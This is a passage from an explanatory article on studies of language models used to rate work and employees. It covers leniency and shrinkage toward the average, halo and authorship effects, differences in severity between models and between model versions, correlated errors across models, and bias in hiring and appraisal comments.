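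Suppose a worker got 3 of the 10 images right on the visible page. A rating of 30 seems obvious but is probably too low. The page may have had a short time limit, or the worker may have been unlucky, and most workers do better than 30%. The best guess lies between 30 and the general average of 42.5. Bayes' rule, the formula for combining what is already known with new evidence, shows where:

best guess = w × page result + (1 − w) × average

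w = variance of true performance ÷ (variance of true performance + variance due to luck)

The variance of true performance is 15.5², or about 240. If each answer independently has a 42.5% chance of being correct, luck gives the percentage correct on ten images a variance of 42.5 × 57.5 ÷ 10, or about 244. The weight w is then 240 ÷ (240 + 244), or roughly a half, and the best guess for this worker is about 36.

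That calculation leaves out the different time limits. For their benchmark, Rilke and Sliwka fitted the straight line that best predicts workers' true performance from their page results. The model's ratings stayed very close to that line. The ratings follow the equation 20.2 + 0.525 × page result, which gives the worker with 3 correct answers a 36. The prompt didn't include Bayes' rule or any instruction to move ratings towards the average.

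The benchmark also shows that bunched ratings can be correct. The model gives a worker with 7 correct answers a 57, so two workers who are 40 points apart on the page are 21 points apart in their ratings. A single page is too little evidence to justify a wider gap. Luck matters less over four pages, so w rises to about 0.8 and the ratings should spread out. Kusterer and Sliwka found that human supervisors adjusted in this way. A ten-point difference in page results changed their ratings by about five points when they saw one page and seven when they saw four. An employer who complains that a manager gives too many 3s should therefore first ask how much of the work the manager sees.

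### Why the model beat the human supervisors

Humans rated the same page result 9.7 points higher when their ratings determined a bonus. The model's ratings changed by less than 0.1 points.

Kusterer and Sliwka explain leniency as a trade-off between generosity and accuracy. In their theory, supervisors start from their best guess of a worker's performance and then raise the score. They raise it more if they care more about the worker or the worker gains more from a higher score, and less if accuracy matters more to them. The theory predicts that paying supervisors for accuracy makes them less lenient, and in the experiment this payment removed about two thirds of the effect of the bonus. Rilke and Sliwka compared the model only with supervisors who earned nothing extra for accuracy, so an employer whose raters are already motivated to be accurate would have less leniency to remove.

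The model's ratings were also closer to workers' true performance than the human ratings were, by 8.9 points without the bonus and 12.6 points with it, after allowing for how misleading the visible page was.

The human supervisors were fairly easy to beat. Kusterer and Sliwka's results imply an average squared error of 543 without the bonus and 734 with it, or typical misses of about 23 and 27 points. A supervisor who ignored the page and gave everyone 42.5 would have missed by only about 16 points, and one who used Bayes' rule perfectly would have missed by about 11. Even the supervisors who were paid for accuracy did worse than a flat 42.5, though their ratings contained some information about who was better, which a flat score would not.

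Generosity accounts for little of this error. With the bonus, supervisors overrated workers by 8.7 points on average, which contributes only about 76 to the squared error of 734. Far more of it came from different supervisors giving very different ratings for the same page result. The page result and the bonus together explained 27% of the variation in human ratings, while the page result alone explained 99% of the variation in the model's. The model was more accurate mostly because it gave workers with the same result nearly the same score.

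Kusterer and Sliwka measured how much supervisors cared about workers by how generously each supervisor shared money with a worker they hadn't rated. The more generous supervisors spent longer on the rating and made smaller errors.

The typing result carries over poorly to most appraisals because the performance information was already a number. A spreadsheet with the formula above would have done as well as the model. Managers seldom have a random sample of someone's work, a count of what was right and the average for others in the job. The supervisors were also strangers who rated one person once, so favouritism and office politics couldn't affect their scores. The model ignored the bonus when it was given a page count, but a manager who knows that a review affects pay may soften the comments that the model is given.

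### Does the leniency come from human writing?

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned to be lenient from its training text, because people tend to write positively about employees and business leaders and avoid very harsh judgements. The model relies on these patterns when a prompt provides no objective standard, but it can use such a standard when given one, as with the typists.

The three studies are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because none of them varied the training text. The typing task also differed from the other two by giving the model a number, an average and a measure of spread, any of which could have reduced the leniency.

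Another part of the typing study made a cleaner comparison by having the model rate the same workers on the two five-point scales. With ordinary labels, 56.5% of workers got a 3, even though the model had all the numbers. With the scale based on fifths, both the leniency and the central tendency disappeared. Given the average and standard deviation, rating on that scale is close to arithmetic. If performance follows a bell curve, the bottom fifth is below about 29% and the top fifth is above about 56%. But the data don't show what counts as "Meets Expectations". A vague scale may therefore be enough to cause central tendency, whatever the training text was like.

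Clear descriptions of each grade don't always solve the problem. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four models score clock drawings by older people, a common test for cognitive impairment. The prompt described all six levels of the scale, from 0 for a drawing nobody would recognise as a clock to 5 for an accurate one. The models still tended to score 0s as 1s and 5s as 4s. Giving GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level, didn't remove the pattern. Some bunching is unavoidable because errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, but image models trained on these drawings matched the full range of scores much better. A tendency to write positively might explain why a model raises the worst scores, but not why it lowers the best ones.

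The training after the general text may matter as much. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, but for 14 of 16 models the total was higher. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, although a model that overstates whichever outcome the question mentions would produce the same result.

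They also compared eleven models before and after their developers trained them to answer as chatbots. The chatbot training raised the total in all four Llama models and lowered it in all five Qwen models. Both versions of each model had learned from the same general text, so the chatbot training must have caused the change. The bias disappeared when a scenario stated the actual rate, much as GPT-5 mini's leniency disappeared when it had the typists' numbers and a clear scale.

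Other evidence suggests that the text a model first learns from can have lasting effects. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its later training. Those built on Llama and those built on Gemma favoured different kinds of words, and in some of them a clear gap remained even after training on more than 630,000 preferences. But the study measured preferences for words about independence or community, and leniency towards employees may not last in the same way.

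Rilke and Sliwka's explanation is plausible for part of what they found. Researchers could test it directly by having the same model rate the same people before and after its chatbot training, or by comparing models trained on more and less flattering text.

Testing only GPT-5 mini is a serious limitation, because models differ in how strictly they score. The evidence for this comes mostly from reviews of research papers. In *GUIDE* (2025), three older models gave papers higher average scores than human reviewers did, and their scores varied much less. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that most of the newer models it tested also scored papers higher than human reviewers did. On one set of conference papers, Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.5 points above the human reviewers, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 points below them. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model in the same line as GPT-5 mini, gave lower scores than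 the human reviewers on all three sets of papers. An employer who assumed that all models are lenient and lowered every score to compensate could underrate people.

Scores can also change when the same model repeats the same task. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate single answers ten times each, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's most common score for that answer. Rilke and Sliwka's totals imply one score per person for each scale and group size, so their first two studies can't show how often a chief executive or an applicant would get a different score if rated again. Other researchers can check this with the same model, GPT-5 mini, only until December 11, 2026, when OpenAI will shut down developers' access to it.

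## Five models rate 744 pieces of written work

Unlike the typists' work, a report or a proposal has no count of correct answers, so checking a model's rating of it requires someone else's judgement. In *From Text to Insight*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) had five language models and a group of human raters judge 744 pieces of written work, and compared both sets of ratings with those of outside experts. The best models' ratings were closer to the experts' than the human raters' were, and the newer models showed very little halo effect. This is the strongest published case so far that a model can reduce rater bias.

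### Models, human raters and experts

The 744 pieces came from two studies, and all were texts that someone had written to complete a task. The five models were GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and DeepSeek v3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Li and colleagues used the human ratings both individually and combined across several raters. They measured both the models and the human raters against the consensus of the outside experts.

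The 2024 preprint of *From Text to Insight* covered only GPT-4. It reported that GPT-4 was more consistent than human raters, and that combining several of its ratings of the same piece gave a score that correlated strongly with pooled human ratings. Comparing a model with pooled human ratings can't show that it is better than people, because every departure from the human score counts as an error, even when the model is right. Using an outside panel as the standard makes it possible to find that either the model or the human raters did better.

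The conclusions changed too. The preprint called models a "reliable and even superior alternative" to human raters for this kind of work, while the published article calls them "reliable supplements". The preprint also warned that models, like people, are prone to halo effects, but the article says this mainly of older models.

### What correlations of 0.62 and 0.50 mean

The highest correlation between a model's ratings and the expert consensus was 0.62, compared with 0.50 for pooled human ratings. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other can account for. That model's ratings account for 38% of the variance in the experts' scores, about one and a half times the 25% for pooled human ratings, but they still leave most of the variance unexplained.

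The model's advantage looks smaller in a practical decision. Suppose an employer picks two pieces at random and asks which is better. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.62 means the model would agree with the experts about 71% of the time, compared with about 67% for the pooled human ratings and 50% for a coin toss. The 0.62 correlation is also the highest any model reached, and the best of several results is usually partly due to luck.

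Some of the shortfall comes from the experts, because no panel is perfectly reliable. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), four people scored 200 descriptions of job tasks, and their average had a reliability of 0.788, which limits any correlation with it to 0.89. If Li and colleagues' panel was about as reliable, the model's correlation with an error-free expert consensus would be 0.70, and that of the pooled human ratings would be 0.56. An unreliable panel lowers both correlations by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is higher.

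### One rater against a crowd

Studies of this kind often compare a model with the average of many people, but compare the people only with one another. This favours the model, because an average contains much less random error than one person's score. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model's scores correlated at 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. It would be fairer to compare the model with a single expert's correlation with the average of the other 15. The Spearman-Brown formula puts that at about 0.34, so the model's correlation is still higher, but by a smaller margin.

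Li and colleagues made the test harder by comparing the models with pooled human ratings. Adding raters to a pool makes its score more accurate, however, so a larger pool could exceed 0.50. Suppose each pool had three people whose scores correlated at 0.52, the traditional figure for supervisors. The pool's reliability would be 0.76, and an unlimited number of similar raters would reach 0.50 ÷ √0.76, or 0.57, which is still below the model's figure. If the three people's scores correlated at only 0.30, the limit would be 0.67, which is above the model's figure. The result could therefore mean that the model beats human raters in general, or only that it beats a small group of them. Beating a small group is already useful to an employer who has one manager per employee.

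### The halo test

The article treats halo as a contextual bias, meaning that something other than the work affects the work's score. The newer models showed "minimal susceptibility" to it, while the abstract describes GPT-4 as "declining 35.6%". It is unclear from the abstract what declined. If GPT-4's scores fell by that proportion, a 4.0 would become a 2.6, so an irrelevant detail could lower an employee's score by more than a full grade. If its correlation with the experts fell by that proportion, a correlation of 0.50 would drop to 0.32. Some employees' scores would then rise and others would fall, and the average might not change.

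Comparing five models also can't show why the newer ones held up better, because they differ in size, developer and training. Greater size probably isn't the reason. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four models score the abstracts of scientific papers on ten criteria. Each model was first given the title, the abstract and the first author's name. In a separate session, it scored the same abstract with an invented CV attached, either impressive or unimpressive. The CV experiments used 500 abstracts from five fields. Another experiment used 1,000 abstracts and attached the names of famous researchers at random.

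Since the abstract stayed the same, any change in its score came from the information about the author. Scores moved both up and down, and they changed less with the smaller models than with the larger ones. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that a model with more knowledge may be easier to influence because it has more information about who is famous. The models they tested, which included Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are older than most of those in Li's study, so both results could be right.

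Training against particular biases is a more promising explanation. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that models reviewing research papers strongly prefer highly ranked institutions but show weaker and less consistent gender effects. It suggests that developers haven't trained models to ignore institutional status. If so, a model could ignore one irrelevant detail about an employee and still react to another.

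Other halo tests support this. In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) gave models invented CVs and had them answer ten questions about each applicant's competence, with and without a description of a hobby. When the hobby was singing, the total score from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, fell by 3.1 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.2. The written descriptions had little effect on most of the models' scores, but photographs in the style of social media posts had more. Kim and colleagues counted a change as halo only if the model's written reasons strayed from the CV in a way that explained the whole change, so their test would miss a model that marked someone down for a hobby but gave reasons drawn only from the CV.

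Printed scores can also hide a preference, because a model produces a score by assigning a probability to each possible number. Suppose it gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% for an unknown author, but 51% and 49% for one at a famous university. If it prints the more likely number, both authors get a 7, although the probability-weighted average is 7.40 for the first and 7.49 for the second. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found this pattern in reviews of research papers, where some final ratings looked neutral while the underlying averages favoured high-status institutions. Information about the authors also changed some decisions to accept or reject a paper. At work, such a preference would be most likely to change an employee's grade when their work falls near the boundary between two grades.

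The evidence is mixed. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one model gave manuscripts an average of 7.43 with no author shown, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with obscure ones. A second model's averages were just as close. But *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that a famous backer's name shifted a model's ratings of business plans by 12 to 13 percentage points.

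Employers may need to test in particular whether a model scores work differently when it is told that an employee used AI. The pilot for *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) had a model score identical documents whose filenames attributed them to different authors. Documents labelled as a chatbot's work scored 0.24 points lower than those labelled with a human name, a little under half the residual standard deviation of 0.54. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern, with experts favoured most, followed by other people, language models and unknown authors. An employee who openly used an approved tool could score lower than a colleague who used it and said nothing.

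All these tests concern information about the author. Halo can also arise within the work, when one strong quality raises the scores for the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this kind of halo in essay marking. A model could pass one kind of test and fail the other.

### When experts and models share a preference

Li and colleagues treat agreement with experts as validity, which works if the experts' consensus mostly reflects the quality of the work. But experts may also reward polish, such as fluent sentences and a confident tone, even when the content is no better. If they do, a model that also rewards polish will correlate more strongly with them.

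An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose quality and polish are unrelated, and that they make up these shares of the variance in each set of scores:

| Scores | Quality | Polish | Everything else | Correlation with experts | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 20% | 20% | – | 0.77 |
| Pooled human raters | 42% | 0% | 58% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Model | 25% | 27% | 48% | 0.62 | 0.50 |

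The model's correlation with the experts is 0.62, of which quality contributes √(0.60 × 0.25), or 0.39, and polish contributes √(0.20 × 0.27), or 0.23. Quality is the only thing the human raters' scores have in common with the experts' scores, so their correlation is √(0.60 × 0.42), or 0.50. Li and colleagues found the same two correlations, yet here the human raters are the better judges of quality.

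There is no evidence that this happened in their study, but models do seem to share such habits. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compared scores from Claude, GPT and Gemini models and attributed part of their agreement to surface features of the writing. The scores agreed more on weak texts, which had obvious flaws, than on good ones. Agreement among models is therefore least informative when an employer is choosing between two strong candidates for promotion.

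Researchers could test whether experts and models both give higher scores to polished prose by having an editor improve the writing in some pieces without changing their content. If both sets of scores rose, the correlation between them would partly reflect style. An even better criterion would be an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the work, such as whether a sales forecast was accurate.

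A consensus can also hide disagreement among the experts. Two experts who give a report a 1 and a 5 produce the same average as two who both give it a 3. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three sets of human ratings used to test models. On every criterion, raters agreed only partly or hardly at all on more than a third of the items. In one set, made up of summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo did significantly worse than a matched human baseline, even on the items where people agreed most. Reporting a model's results separately for pieces the experts agreed on and pieces that divided them would show whether it does well when there is a clear answer.

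### What a correlation leaves out

Correlation measures whether two raters put pieces in a similar order with similar spacing, regardless of how high or low their scores are. Suppose the experts give three employees' reports a 2, a 3 and a 4, and a model gives them a 4, a 4.5 and a 5. The correlation is a perfect 1. But if a bonus requires a 4, one employee would get a bonus under the experts' scores and all three would under the model's. So a correlation of 0.62 doesn't rule out the leniency that Rilke and Sliwka found when a model had no objective standard.

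Reporting the average difference between the model's scores and the experts' would show this. *Execution and Evaluation* reported that difference for its job-task scores. The model's average was 1.4 points below the average of the four human scorers. The scorers' own averages were up to 18.8 points apart, so the model was closer to the group average than some of the scorers were.

### From one text to a year of work

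Rating a single text is easier than appraising an employee. The rater has all of the work on the page, whereas a supervisor sees only part of an employee's year and remembers even less. According to the preprint, models suit only "specific forms of performance evaluation". An account manager's reports, for example, give a model little information about how that person calmed an angry client or trained a new colleague.

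In jobs that are mostly writing, an employer could have a model rate 20 of an employee's reports over the year and average the scores. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but a preference for a certain style would remain, because the employee probably wrote all 20 in much the same way. The average would also depend on who chose the reports and who handed out the assignments. A manager can still favour someone by giving them projects with good data and a clear question, which are easier to write up well.

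## Models as raters with their own severity: twelve models marking 2,377 essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli measured how strictly twelve models mark essays, which a correlation like Li and colleagues' 0.62 doesn't show. Sunkavalli used the tests that psychologists use on human raters. The models, from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from a public dataset.

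### Every model marks every essay

In a crossed design, every rater judges the same work. Each of the twelve models marked each of the 977 Portuguese essays three times, which makes 35,172 marks. A person spending five minutes on each essay would need 244 hours to mark them all three times, and would remember some of them from the previous round. Sunkavalli paid about $460 in model fees for the whole project.

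Workplaces rarely have every rater judge the same people. *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* (2008) describes a common pattern in which raters and ratees are "neither fully crossed nor nested", so some employees share a rater and others don't. If one manager's ratings average 4.2 and another's average 3.6, the first manager may be more lenient or may have a better team. When all the raters mark the same essays, a gap in their averages can only come from differences between the raters.

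The design was complete except for the English essays, which only eleven of the twelve models marked. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

### A spread of 219 points

An ENEM essay gets up to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a total of 1,000. This table shows how far seven of the models were from the human marks on average, and how closely their marks correlated with them:

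| Model | Average difference from human marks | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the most severe model were 219 points apart on the same essays, yet all twelve correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56. An employer who chose the model with the highest correlation would get Opus 4.6, which adds a new bias by marking essays 147 points below the human level.

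The human marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody knows how reliable the markers were. It is therefore uncertain which model was closest to the right level, but this doesn't affect the 219-point gap between the models.

The English essays offer a better human comparison, because two trained people had marked each one. The two markers' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. A range across eleven models will be wider than a gap between two people, but after allowing for this, Sunkavalli found that the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained markers' did. Managers seldom get that kind of training, so they probably differ from one another more than these markers did.

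The crossed design can also distinguish a rater who is lenient with everyone from one who favours a particular person, which Scullen's 360-degree ratings couldn't do. Differences in severity between models accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Portuguese marks. Another 14.3% came from models rating particular essays higher or lower than their usual severity would predict, and 7.8% came from changes between repeated calls. Most of the rest came from differences between the essays.

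A model's severity depends on the task and the instructions, so an employer can't look it up in a table like this one. Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe model on the Portuguese essays, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most severe on the English ones. When Sunkavalli reworded the instructions, about 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order of severity on the Portuguese essays, but only 78% did on the English ones. All eleven models were stricter than the human markers on the English essays, whereas GPT-5 mini was lenient with the job applications in Rilke and Sliwka's study.

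Models also differ in severity outside essay marking. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments for hate speech on ten questions. The models ordered the comments much as people did, with a correlation of 0.92 between the models' scale and the human one, but they had a much higher threshold for rating a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence. Among a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for rating a comment as hateful.

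### Rankings and cut-offs

Like a severe manager, a model that is equally severe with everyone still ranks people correctly but can push some of them below a cut-off. Comparisons between departments are also unreliable if the departments use different models or versions.

Suppose one department's model marks everyone 10 points too low on a 100-point scale, and another's marks everyone 2 points too high. An employee who deserves 72 in the first department and one who deserves 60 in the second both get 62. The ranking within each department is still correct, but a combined ranking would wrongly treat these two employees as equals. If the gap between Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 carried over to a five-point appraisal scale, equally good employees in departments using those two models would be rated almost 0.9 points apart.

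Sunkavalli tested a cut-off of 600 points on the Portuguese essays. With Nova Lite, 56% of all the essays would have passed on the human mark but failed on the model's. Correcting the model's average with 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed on the model's mark and failed on the human one. About a quarter of the results therefore still disagreed with the website markers. The typical model wrongly failed 66% of one set of English essays, compared with 4% for a trained human marker judged by the same standard.

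A constant correction works only if the model is equally severe with good and bad work. On the Portuguese essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human mark for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because an essay can land in the bottom fifth when a human marker was too harsh with it, and a correct mark from the model then looks generous.

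To get around this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one trained marker's scores and compared the models with the other marker. The models still squeezed scores towards the middle on two of the four sets of essays, but not on the third, and they spread scores out on the fourth. Zhang and colleagues also found squeezed scores for clock drawings, and removing the medical terms from the instructions didn't help. If scores are squeezed this way at work, the strongest employees lose the most, and raising everyone's score by the same amount would leave the weakest ones overrated.

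### New versions mark differently

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the Portuguese essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 marked them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points stricter than Llama 3.3, and Opus 4.6 was 19 points stricter than Opus 4.5.

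This drop equals about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks. If an employer switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two annual reviews, a similar drop would look like a decline in everyone's work. Agreement with human marks clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity moved. An employer that tracked agreement would therefore often notice that something had changed, but couldn't tell from agreement alone whether the new version was harsher or by how much.

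Newer models show even larger shifts. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that Claude rated worth accepting fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5, released seven months later, and no paper moved the other way. Human reviewers gave a favourable rating in about 24% of all their reviews for the conference, so by that standard the older version was too lenient and the newer one too strict. In a smaller sample, telling both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted widened the gap, with Opus 4.6 favouring 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 favouring 12%.

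To find the cause, Guo also removed the scores from both versions' written reviews and had each version assign a score from the review text alone. Replacing an Opus 4.6 review with an Opus 5.5 review of the same paper lowered the share of favourable scores by 35 percentage points. The newer reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older ones 12, and another model found that the papers' text supported more than 80% of the weaknesses in both. Part of the newer version's severity therefore comes from finding more real faults. An employee whose report goes to a newer model may get a longer list of fair criticisms and a lower score, even if the report is no worse than last year's.

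The two versions partly agreed on how the papers ranked. On 57 papers, their estimates of each paper's rank correlated at 0.73, but their shares of favourable ratings differed by 44 percentage points.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found cases where rankings did worse. They had older and newer versions of three open models score research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the one before it, so updates don't always make a model stricter. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a different, specific explanation for each. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% differed between versions. Some of that turnover would occur even if the same version scored everything twice, but an employer who gives bonuses to the top 30% could still see many of the recipients change after an update.

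### Repeating the question

One simple response to an unreliable rater is to ask again and average the answers. In Sunkavalli's study, nine models reached a reliability of 0.80 across repeats with one call, and the other three needed two. Much of the remaining variation came from "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

Marking consistently did little to make the models accurate. After averaging three calls, Sonnet 4.6 still differed from the human marks by a typical 243 points (root-mean-square error). Its constant severity of 189 points accounts for 189² ÷ 243², or about 60%, of the squared error, and averaging more calls to the same model can't remove it. Without that severity, the typical error would still be about 153 points. The best model came closer to a trained marker's scores than a second trained marker did on only one of the four sets of English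 essays.

### A halo result that reversed

To measure halo, Sunkavalli first estimated the mark each model would give an essay on each criterion, based on the essay's overall quality, the model's severity and the criterion's difficulty, and then compared the actual marks with these estimates. If a model often gives an essay higher marks than expected for both grammar and argument, one impression of the essay is probably affecting both marks.

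These residuals correlated at 0.26 on average for the models and 0.15 for trained human markers, so the models seemed to show a stronger halo effect. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the models' figure came from the five Portuguese criteria and the human figure from English essays marked on other criteria.

Sunkavalli therefore had the models mark the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, and the result reversed. The models' median halo figure was 0.19 on one set of essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human markers. On the other set it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The human marks were the same in both analyses, but their halo figures rose because the calculation now included the models' marks when estimating each essay's quality. A measure that depends this much on who else is in the analysis can't settle the question, which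 Sunkavalli regards as open. He admits that he might not have run the second test if the first had favoured the models.

Asking the six cheapest models to score each criterion in a separate call cut their median halo from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Five opinions or one opinion five times

Averaging helps only when the errors differ, and a small example shows how much this matters. Suppose employees' true performance has a variance of 1 and a single rating adds error with a variance of 0.92. The reliability of one rating is 1 ÷ 1.92, or 0.52, the traditional figure for supervisors. If k ratings have errors that correlate at ρ, the error variance of their average is:

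error variance = 0.92 × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k]

For five independent raters, ρ is 0 and the error falls to 0.184. The reliability is 1 ÷ 1.184, or 0.84, as in the Spearman-Brown formula. If the five ratings are calls to one model whose errors correlate at 0.9, the error is 0.92 × (0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 5), or 0.846, and the reliability is only 0.54. A thousand calls would raise it to just 0.55, because averaging doesn't reduce the error that all the calls share.

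The 0.9 is an assumption. Sunkavalli's variance figures imply a correlation of about 0.65 between two calls to the same model, if we ignore constant severity and treat whatever the models agree on as correct. Five calls would then reach 0.60. Mistakes that all the models share would raise the correlation and lower the 0.60.

Using models from different companies helps less than it might seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their mistakes. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.56. They convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

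equivalent judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

For these three models, this gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. If five models from different companies shared errors to the same degree in the appraisal example, the results would compare like this:

| Source of five ratings | Correlation between errors | Remaining error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent raters | 0 | 0.184 | 0.84 |
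| Five companies' models | 0.56 | 0.596 | 0.63 |
| One model, five calls | 0.9 | 0.846 | 0.54 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar conclusion after asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges, and changing the instructions or the temperature made almost no difference. Kohli estimates that panels of people provided roughly twice as much independent information.

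More independence doesn't guarantee better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added weaker models to three leading ones, the larger panel had more independent information, but its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.5%. Both studies used questions with a limited choice of answers, and errors on a rating scale may be more or less correlated than errors on those questions.

### The same bias at ten companies

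Shared errors also matter when they affect one group more than others. Someone rated unfairly by a human manager can hope for better from the next one, but has less reason to if the next employer uses a model with the same bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) warned that the same applicants could be screened out everywhere, and Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, measured which groups this would affect. Neither their study, which is about hiring, nor Sunkavalli's, which is about student essays, covers staff appraisal.

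Bone and colleagues asked ten open models, each from a different company, which of two invented applicants to interview for a job vacancy. They created 760 pairs of applicants across 76 occupations. In each pair, they changed one applicant's name to suggest race and gender, and the graduation year to suggest age. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the applicants' order reversed in half the runs. They counted an applicant as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one.

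This happened to 17.3% of applicants, and to between 12.2% and 21.7% depending on their race, gender and age. If each model had decided by coin toss, the figure would have been about 1%. Most of the agreement probably isn't bias, since ten good judges should all prefer a clearly better applicant. The differences between groups are stronger evidence of bias, because the same profiles appeared under every combination of race, gender and age. Older applicants were excluded 20.1% of the time and younger ones 14.5%. The models tended to favour Black and female applicants, but those preferences affected exclusion less than age did.

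Before their chatbot training, the models excluded only 5.6% of applicants overall, and between 2.9% and 8.3% by group. The training made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the vacancy, which made them agree more. It also made eight of the ten less favourable to older applicants.

All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and they saw short profiles instead of full CVs. Larger commercial models might behave differently. Employers would also write their own instructions, which could make the models' decisions less alike.

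In a second version of the experiment, the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, which is closer to how an appraisal works. Chatbot training lowered older applicants' ratings relative to younger ones' by only 0.075 points on average. After the training, exclusion rates ranged from 47% to 55% across groups, again varying mainly by age. A difference that small would rarely change a rating by itself, but it could decide the outcome for people close to a cut-off, and it would tend to disadvantage older people at every employer.

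## How bias passes from the source text into the model's judgement

A model that scores employees from written comments adds its own severity to any bias already in the comments. Suppose a manager dislikes Ben. She remembers the deadline he missed better than the three projects he finished early, so her notes mention only the deadline. She calls his work "adequate" but would call the same work from Ana "steady". Ben's self-review is modest and informal, while Ana had a chatbot polish hers. Four of Ben's colleagues send in bland comments and a fifth describes how he kept an angry client, but a summary reduces all five to "a solid member of the team". Nobody has written anything false, but each step makes Ben look worse, and the model that gives the final score can't recover what the earlier steps left out.

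Most tests of these steps used texts other than appraisals. The best evidence from real appraisals concerns the manager's choice of words.

### Scoring managers' comments

In *Taking It Easy*, Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer (2024) had GPT-4 score comments on a scale from 1 to 5, using six sets of appraisals. Two sets were annual reviews, from a US financial services company and a European wholesaler. In the other four, managers recruited online rated their staff, or students with jobs rated their bosses. Each comment came with a numerical rating from the same rater. The researchers also scored 1,043 of the comments themselves, with two of them reading each comment.

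GPT-4 read the comments about as well as one more expert would have. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of the two expert readings and at 0.61 with the raters' own numbers. The reliability of one expert's reading was 0.79 and that of the average was 0.88, so a third expert would correlate with the average at about √(0.79 × 0.88), or 0.83. The article concludes that GPT-4 was more reliable than a single expert because 0.84 is higher than 0.79, but an average of two readings is easier to match than a single one.

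Like an expert who has never met the employee, the model has to take the manager's words at face value. If the manager's fondness for Ana shows in the wording, it will probably affect the score. The study can't show how large this effect is, because it had no independent measure of performance. The correlation of 0.61 doesn't help, since a comment and a rating by the same manager could agree because both reflect either the employee's work or the manager's feelings.

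Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing comments and ratings from two managers who know the same employees. If a model's scores for one manager's comments matched that manager's ratings much better than the other manager's, the extra agreement would come from the first manager's own view. Researchers could also make comments harsher without changing the facts and measure how far the scores fall. No published study seems to have done either with appraisal comments, so nobody knows how much of a manager's bias a model passes on.

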